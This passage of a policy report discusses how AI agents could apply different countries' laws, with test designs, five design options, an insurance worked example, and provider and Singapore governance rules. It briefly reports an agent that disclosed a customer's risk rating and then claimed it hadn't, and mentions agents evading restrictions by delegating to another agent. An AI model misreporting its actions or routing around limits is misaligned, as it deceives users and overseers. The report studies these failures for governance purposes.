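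Asking models in the local language helped only a little. The clearest evidence comes from Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced this difference in English or Arabic. Translating a test therefore can't replace telling a model which country it is dealing with, and even that may not be enough.

### A test that changes the law

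None of these tests shows whether an agent changes its behaviour when the applicable law changes. A better test would keep the language and task the same and change only the jurisdiction. English would work well because people use it at work in Nairobi, Kampala, Johannesburg and Los Angeles, and a foreign customer may use it in Berlin or Seoul.

Each task would come in a pair. The agent would get the same file and the same request twice, and only the facts that determine the applicable law would change, such as where the customer and the deployer are. The pairs could look like this:

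| Request, always in English | Stricter place | More permissive place |
|---|---|---|
| Store a form that names a customer's wife | Nairobi: family details are sensitive data | Kampala: the name is ordinary personal data |
| Analyse a bank customer's spending without asking for her consent | Kampala: financial information is special personal data | Johannesburg: financial history is ordinary personal data |
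| Recommend a fixed deposit at a named bank, without a licence | Johannesburg: this is financial advice | Berlin: this normally falls outside the EU's definition of investment advice |
| Post a true and provable accusation against a doctor, out of spite | Seoul: possibly a crime | Los Angeles: lawful |

Kampala and Johannesburg each appear on both sides, so an agent couldn't succeed by treating one country as generally strict. The agent should get credit only if it handles both halves of a pair correctly. An agent that refused everything, or agreed to everything, would be right in half of the individual cases but score zero on pairs.

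Some test pairs should name different countries whose laws give the same answer. For example, designing a schedule for coming off an epilepsy medicine is probably a doctor's job in all four cities of the insurance example. If the agent refuses in Nairobi but helps in Berlin, it is reacting to the place name rather than the law.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) varied the country in thousands of questions about etiquette and found that the country affected AI models' choices more than a person's age or gender did. The models were more willing to put personal preference above custom in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones.

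The test should also vary how the agent learns where it is. In one version the user would name the city, and in another the agent would have to work it out from an address or phone number in the file. In a third, nothing would reveal the place, and the right response would be to ask or to do only what is lawful in both places. Another version would include the text of the relevant law. An agent that fails only without the text didn't know the law, while one that fails both times has trouble applying it, as GPT-4-turbo did in SafeWorld.

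The hardest part would be deciding the correct answers. Two lawyers from each jurisdiction could answer every case separately, citing the provision and the date. They would sometimes disagree, for example over whether consent is enough to process sensitive data in Kenya. Those cases should stay in the test, marked as disputed, and agents should get credit for pointing out the doubt. Someone would also have to update the answers as laws change. For example, South Korea may stop punishing true statements, and an old answer key would then penalise agents for applying the new law.

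After getting these results, the testers could rerun the Nairobi cases in Kiswahili. The law would stay the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour from the English version, beyond normal variation between runs, would come from the language. The joint exercise could not separate the effects of language and law because it never varied the law.

For bans such as Thailand's law against insulting the king, a test would need a separate score for whether the agent knows about the ban and warns the user. Discussing the king should not lower the agent's score.

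## Ways to build an agent for many sets of rules

Before anyone can test whether an agent handles Kenyan and German law differently, its provider has to decide whether it should. Some designs ignore the user's country altogether, while others depend on knowing it. There are five main options:

| Design | What the agent does | What it has to know about place |
|---|---|---|
| Home rules | Applies the rules of the provider's own country everywhere | Nothing |
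| Strictest rule | Applies the most restrictive rule of any country it serves | Nothing about the user, but the law of every country served |
| Country settings | Applies a fixed set of rules for the user's country | Where the user is |
| Act by act | Works out which law governs each step before taking it | Where the user, deployer, recipient, server and data subjects are |
| Common minimum | Follows a short list of shared rules and sends doubtful acts to a person | Enough to notice a doubt |

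### Home rules

The provider's lawyers turn the law they know best into one policy, the provider trains its model on that policy, and the agent applies it to every request. The agent never has to work out where anyone is, so it can't get that wrong. The provider also avoids collecting its users' locations, which count as sensitive data in China and, if precise, in California.

The best argument for home rules is that everyone knows what to expect. The provider can publish one policy and test it once, which even a start-up with one lawyer can afford. A student in Bangkok gets the same account of the Thai monarchy as a student in Boston.

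This design fails where the home country has no rule. An agent built on California's privacy law would have no rule against emailing a Nairobi customer's marital status to her employer. A provider can also end up applying home rules without choosing to. The survey comparison by Eriksson and colleagues suggests that models given no information about a place may default to something like American norms.

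### The strictest rule

For each type of content, lawyers pick the most restrictive rule among the countries that the agent serves, then merge these rules into one policy. Everywhere it operates, the agent would ask for explicit consent before using a pharmacy receipt, as it would in Berlin, and for a parent's consent before using a child's name, as it would in Nairobi.

A company with this design can tell every regulator that its agent does at least what local law demands. The agent's mistakes are also easier to repair, because it can later send a document it wrongly withheld but can't recall one it has already sent. The approach works well for rights that place little burden on other people. For example, in 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights, such as seeing and deleting one's data, to consumers worldwide.

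It works badly for bans on speech and advice. As with worldwide removal orders, users everywhere lose whatever any one country forbids.

An agent also can't pick the strictest rule when one law requires what another forbids, because neither is stricter. It can always obey two bans at once by doing neither thing. If Kenya restricts sharing children's names and Germany restricts sharing convictions, the agent can withhold both. But if one law orders a disclosure that another prohibits, the agent breaks a law whether or not it discloses.

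This happens in practice. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can make an American provider hand over a customer's stored messages, wherever the server is. Article 48 of the GDPR recognises a foreign order to disclose personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Unless the company has another legal ground for the transfer, it must either defy the warrant or breach the GDPR. The insurer faces the same problem when a Los Angeles judge orders it to produce the pharmacy receipt, which the wording of Kenya's Act forbids.

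OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to default to inaction when its highest-level principles conflict. That is sensible when both principles are bans, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between a ban and a duty, because doing nothing breaches the duty. In that case, the most an agent can usefully do is preserve the data, disclose nothing yet and alert a lawyer before the deadline.

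### Country settings

With country settings, local lawyers write a separate set of rules for each country. When a customer signs in, the software reads her country from her account or her phone's location and loads the matching rules. The agent follows these rules until she moves or the lawyers change them.

This design is easy to check and update. A lawyer in Nairobi can read the Kenyan rules from start to finish and approve them. If South Korea stops punishing true statements, the company changes one file and leaves the other countries' files unchanged. Testers can also swap the settings and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as it should.

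The most common failure is that the software applies only the rules of the customer's country. In the cross-border claim, the Kenyan settings would leave out German defamation law, which has the stronger connection to the customer's post about the doctor in Berlin.

Locating a user is also harder than it seems. A VPN can make a user in Seoul appear to be in Los Angeles, and so can an employer that routes its internet traffic through an American office. Even the correct country may be too broad, since Nigeria would need different settings for Kano and Lagos. If the user is travelling, the company has to choose between her home and her present location, and the right choice can depend on the law in question.

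### Working out the rule for each act

Kolt and colleagues describe some of the tools that an agent would need to work out the applicable law itself. It could use location data, information about the user and deployer, and contracts that name a governing law. It could then look up the rules in databases for each jurisdiction that someone keeps up to date, with further instructions in its prompt and the software around the model. A full procedure might look like this:

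1. Describe the act: what the agent would send or say, to whom, and for what purpose.
2. Find out where the user, deployer, recipient, server and data subjects are.
3. List the countries whose law could plausibly apply.
4. Look up each country's rule for this kind of act.
5. Go ahead if every rule allows the act, or look for a smaller act that they all allow.
6. Stop and ask a person if the rules conflict or an important fact is missing.

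For the post about the drunk doctor, the agent would work out that the customer is in Nairobi and the doctor is in Berlin. It would see that both Kenyan and German law would make the customer prove her claim, and offer to post only what she saw.

The argument for this design is that laws mostly apply to acts and the people they affect, not to user accounts. It is the only one of the four automatic designs that could take the doctor in Berlin into account. It can also be more permissive than the strictest rule, because it applies a restriction only if a country linked to the act imposes it.

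But the procedure can go wrong at many points. If an agent got each of the first five steps right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only 77% of the time. Kolt and colleagues call for tests of how accurately systems determine the jurisdiction, since the location of third parties can complicate this.

The second step also creates a privacy problem. To protect the husband's data under the right law, the agent may have to find out where he lives, which it wouldn't otherwise need to know for the claim. A user who wants a looser rule can also just say she is in Los Angeles. An agent could take her word for it when answering a general question about bonds, but it should check where she is before doing anything that affects someone else.

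### A common minimum and a person

The fifth design uses the rules that the countries share. Lawyers write a short list of things the agent must never do in any country it serves, such as designing a schedule for coming off an epilepsy drug. They write a second list of acts that are lawful in all of them, such as explaining what a bond is. The agent refuses requests on the first list, carries out those on the second, and sends the rest to a person, who can ask a local lawyer.

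This design works best where the law is unsettled. For example, nobody knows for certain whether consent is enough to process sensitive data in Kenya, and a lookup that returned "yes" would hide that doubt. A person can also negotiate with a court or regulator when two laws conflict, and a company can hold that person responsible for the decision.

When an agent sends a person the acts that countries disagree on, the review queue grows as the agent serves more countries, because those countries agree on less. The reviewer may be in the wrong country to know the answer, or may start approving everything after many similar files. The reviewer also sees the sensitive data, which can amount to another disclosure.

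### The insurance file in numbers

The table of the customer's file in four cities makes a rough comparison possible. It contains five items: her marital status, her children's names, her bank balance, a pharmacy receipt and her husband's conviction. The example rests on these invented assumptions:

- The insurer has 1,000 customers in each city. They have identical files, and each asks the agent to send hers to her employer.
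- The agent should hold back items that the local data protection law lists as sensitive or puts under a special rule, and share the others. In Nairobi it should hold back everything except the conviction. In Berlin and Seoul it should hold back the receipt and the conviction, and in Los Angeles the children's names and the receipt.
- The agent mistakes the customer's city for one of the other three in 10% of files, and each wrong city is equally likely.
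- An agent that works act by act also misreads the law on 5% of items.
- Human reviewers always know the city, but make mistakes on 5% of the items they check.

The second assumption simplifies a lot. Under it, the bank balance counts as sensitive in Kenya, the children are under 16, the insurer knows this and analyses the receipts, and other statutes are left out. It also requires the insurer to have an ordinary legal ground for sharing each remaining item, which is doubtful for the husband's conviction.

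There are 20,000 items in all, and the agent should share exactly half of them:

| Design | Items wrongly shared | Items wrongly withheld | Files a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home rules, from Los Angeles | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Strictest rule | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Country settings, location always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Country settings, location wrong in 10% of files | 467 | 467 | 0 |
| Act by act, with both kinds of error | 920 | 920 | 0 |
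| Common minimum and a person | 300 | 500 | 4,000 |

Under home rules, the agent wrongly shares the marital status and bank balance of every customer in Nairobi. In Berlin and Seoul it wrongly shares the conviction and withholds the children's names. Under a German provider's home rules, the totals would be the same, but three quarters of the wrongful disclosures would involve customers in Nairobi.

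If the agent applies the strictest country's rule to each item, its email is empty in all four cities, because Kenyan law protects four of the five items and German and Korean law protect the fifth.

Country settings do much better even with an unreliable detector. If the agent mistakes a customer in Nairobi for one in Berlin, it wrongly shares three items and withholds one. Across all twelve possible mix-ups, a file with the wrong city leads to an average of about 1.2 wrongful disclosures and 1.2 wrongful refusals. The strictest rule would be preferable only if a wrongful disclosure were more than about 20 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. That ratio is too high for marital status but perhaps not for an HIV diagnosis.

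Working act by act does worse here because everyone involved in a file is in the same city, so the extra analysis only adds errors. It would do better with families spread across countries. Suppose some Los Angeles customers have husbands and children in Nairobi. A customer's marriage is also a fact about her husband, and Kenya's Act covers data about people located there, but an agent using the Los Angeles settings would share that fact.

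Even then, country settings would lead to fewer wrongful disclosures unless more than half of the Los Angeles customers had such families. If the agent misread the law on 1% of items instead of 5%, that threshold would fall to about one customer in ten. The case for this design therefore depends on how often a company's work crosses borders and how well its agent reads the law.

Under the common minimum, every file goes to a person, because the receipt is the only item the four cities treat alike. At three minutes a file, that is 200 hours of work.

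Results are better with a mixed design, in which the agent uses country settings but sends a file to a person whenever the customer's address, phone number and payment card point to different countries. If this check catches 80% of the files with the wrong city and also flags 5% of the others, a person reads 500 files, and the agent and reviewers together wrongly share 156 items and wrongly withhold another 156. Almost all of the improvement comes from asking for help when the evidence about location conflicts, which the agent can do without knowing foreign law.

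### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI's 2025 document combines a common minimum with country settings. Its "red-line principles" apply to all deployments and rule out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance. Below these, it ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override down to guidelines that users can change by how they ask. When OpenAI adapts the model to a country in its own consumer products, it may override only the guidelines, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

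The exception for legal compliance could let a government remove a great deal. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on localisation, sets some limits. Adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents. If a law requires something to be omitted, ChatGPT must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, and it must also identify anything added. In Estonia, OpenAI is trying out a localised version for students that uses the local curriculum.

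A notice in the response is much better than one in a policy that few users will read, because users learn what is missing when it matters. But OpenAI promises such notices only in products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages developers who build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. An insurer with its own agent built on an OpenAI model could therefore leave things out without telling users, unless another rule stopped it.

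The promise also works better for answers than for actions. An agent that sorts a user's email may hide a message because of a local law without writing a response where a notice would naturally appear. The provider would have to add the notice to the log or the summary.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds that the red lines are unchanged, but that the description of the root rules now puts more emphasis on exposing private information and violating applicable laws. He considers this change of emphasis a mistake.

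Emphasising "applicable laws" helps only once someone has worked out which laws apply. Mowshowitz reports another addition, that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This may matter more for agents. Without it, an agent in Berlin that isn't allowed to send a medical letter abroad could have a second agent send it.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it sets a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise asks Claude to weigh values including privacy and the rule of law. Deployers can narrow what Claude does, for example to fit local law, but can't turn it against its users. Whatever the deployer's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, and refuse to take part in clearly illegal acts against them, such as unauthorized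 data collection.

Both companies therefore want users to know when something is missing, and OpenAI also promises to tell them why. A user in Kampala who learns that the agent refused because of a law can look for the answer elsewhere or object to the law. If she learns only that the agent can't help, she may think the question has no answer.

Anthropic's usage policy works more like a common minimum standard that includes human review. The version in force from September 2025 covers consumer uses in fields such as insurance, health care, finance and law. When Claude gives advice or helps make decisions that directly affect people in these fields, a qualified professional must review the output first, and the deployer must disclose that it used AI. The requirement is the same in Berlin and Nairobi, so the deployer doesn't need to know whether local law treats a sentence about bonds as advice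 that requires a licence, but it must arrange a review even where local law wouldn't require one.

Providers can also withhold a product from a region, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health. This is a country setting that turns off the whole product, and it too depends on knowing where people are. Other regional restrictions depend on where the model runs. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's announcements, customers who require their requests to run on computers in the United Arab Emirates can't use GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic began restricting access by ownership as well in September 2025, when it barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate.

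### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework offers a way to decide which of an agent's actions need human involvement. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched it at the World Economic Forum on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

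Version 1.5, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), came out in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Its publisher is the country's regulator for media and digital technology. The framework asks organisations to do four things:

1. assess the risks and limit what the agent can do before using it;
2. make particular people accountable for it;
3. build in technical controls, test them and keep monitoring;
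4. give users the information and training they need to use it responsibly.

The first step separates what an agent can do from how freely it decides. An agent that can only read a database is limited even if it plans its own work, whereas an agent with a web browser can do nearly anything a person could do with one. IMDA's risk factors include reversibility, access to sensitive data, access to outside systems and the complexity of the task. They don't include which country's law applies, but the list isn't meant to be complete, so a company working across borders can add that factor.

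IMDA's example of sorting acts by risk comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The answers put the requests into three groups:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Resolve it once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample later |
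| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between two systems | Find the cause and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changing security settings | Nothing |

An insurer shouldn't expect to automate 60% of its requests, because the actions that matter in this report are mostly hard to undo. A mistaken password reset can be corrected in a minute, but an insurer can't take back a diagnosis it has disclosed to an employer. Asking the user to confirm also protects less, because other people can be affected. Someone who asks for a password reset bears most of the consequences herself, while the customer who confirms the email to her employer also exposes her husband.

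IMDA recognises that reviewers may come to trust an agent too much, and suggests monitoring how often they overrule it and how long they take. If a reviewer approved 200 cross-border files in an hour and rejected none, the insurer would have good reason to doubt she had read them.

In the framework's case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The insurer's email software could hold any message from the Kenyan office that contains family details until someone approves it. This would be safer than writing "do not email family details in Kenya" in the prompt.

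### An inventory of what the agent does

To place such controls, a deployer has to know every way its agent can affect someone. The deployer can list these in the inventory of external actions that Nannini and colleagues propose. They also show which EU laws apply to typical agents. A customer service agent falls under the GDPR and the AI Act's transparency rules, and under the Digital Services Act if it works on an online platform. It may also count as high-risk if it takes part in decisions about credit or insurance. A finance agent comes under MiFID II if it gives investment advice.

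The insurer's agent would start in the customer service group and cross into the finance group when the customer asked about her payout. An inventory should therefore list actions, not just products. For the insurance example, it might look like this, with a last column for the design that suits each action:

| Action | Data and systems | People affected | Laws to check | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
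| Read the file | All five items; claims database | Customer, husband, children | Data protection | Country settings |
| Email the file to her employer | Same items; email | The same people | Data protection, transfers abroad | Country settings, and a person if anyone involved is abroad |
| Answer about the medicine | Receipt; chat | Customer | Medical practice, medical devices | Common minimum: leaflet and urgent warnings, but no dosing schedule |
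| Answer about the payout | Balance; chat | Customer | Investment advice | Country settings |
| Post about the doctor | Her account of the visit; review site | Doctor, readers | Defamation, data protection | Act by act, with a person's approval |
| Save a note for later | Anything it read or inferred; memory | Anyone in the note | Data protection | Common minimum: no inferred illnesses |

No single design suits every row of the table. The insurer handles thousands of files in the same way, so it is worth paying lawyers to write settings for them. Posts about named people are rarer and more varied, and the person who could sue is often in another country.

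Engineers can also use the inventory to decide what to block. If the agent can send data only to listed recipients, it can't switch to an unapproved translation service in Singapore when the German one fails. An agent with an open web browser needs a different limit, such as a rule that it can read any site but can't type personal data into one.

An inventory goes out of date when someone adds a tool or the agent's behaviour changes. The insurer could compare the actions in its logs with the inventory each week and investigate any that aren't listed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's main requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also want limits on an agent's access to be placed outside the language model, as IMDA advises.

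### Records of which rule the agent applied

The GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles. A list of sent emails isn't enough for that, because it doesn't show why the agent thought that Kenyan law applied or which version of the rule it used. For each act that discloses, publishes, advises or pays, the deployer needs a record that someone else can check later. This one is for the customer's post:

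| Question | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| What did the user request? | A public review saying that her doctor was drunk |
| Where are the people involved, and how did the agent know? | Customer in Nairobi, from her policy; doctor in Berlin, from his invoice |
| Which laws did it consider? | Kenyan and German defamation law |
| Which rule did it apply? | The speaker must prove a damaging claim; insurer's rules of December 1, 2026 |
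| What did it do? | Posted only what she saw: slurred speech and unfinished sentences |
| Who approved it? | A named claims manager, at 15:10 |
| What did it tell the user? | Why it suggested different wording, and that she could post her own |

The record of where each location came from matters most when the agent gets one wrong. It shows whether the agent made a reasonable mistake, such as relying on an invoice with a Berlin address after the doctor had moved to Vienna, or guessed from his surname. Recording the date of the rules protects the insurer if a law changes later, since an act that was lawful in December may be unlawful by March.

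The email or payment software, not the language model, should write the record of what happened. In the refund test by Baek and colleagues, an agent revealed a customer's risk rating and then reported that it hadn't. A model's stated reasons can help a reviewer, but they are weak evidence of what the agent did.

The records are personal data too, and could become the most revealing file the insurer has. An entry should record that a pharmacy receipt was withheld without naming the medicine. IMDA warns that sensitive data can accidentally end up in logs when several agents share memory and intermediate results. The insurer therefore has to limit who can read the records and decide when to delete them. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and an insurer may want to keep some for as long as a customer or a doctor could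 sue.

The agent should also record its refusals. People may complain when the agent wrongly discloses their data, but a customer who doesn't get an answer often won't know that the law allowed one. If the records show that the agent refuses to explain bonds in Berlin ten times as often as in Los Angeles, the insurer can find the faulty setting and correct it.
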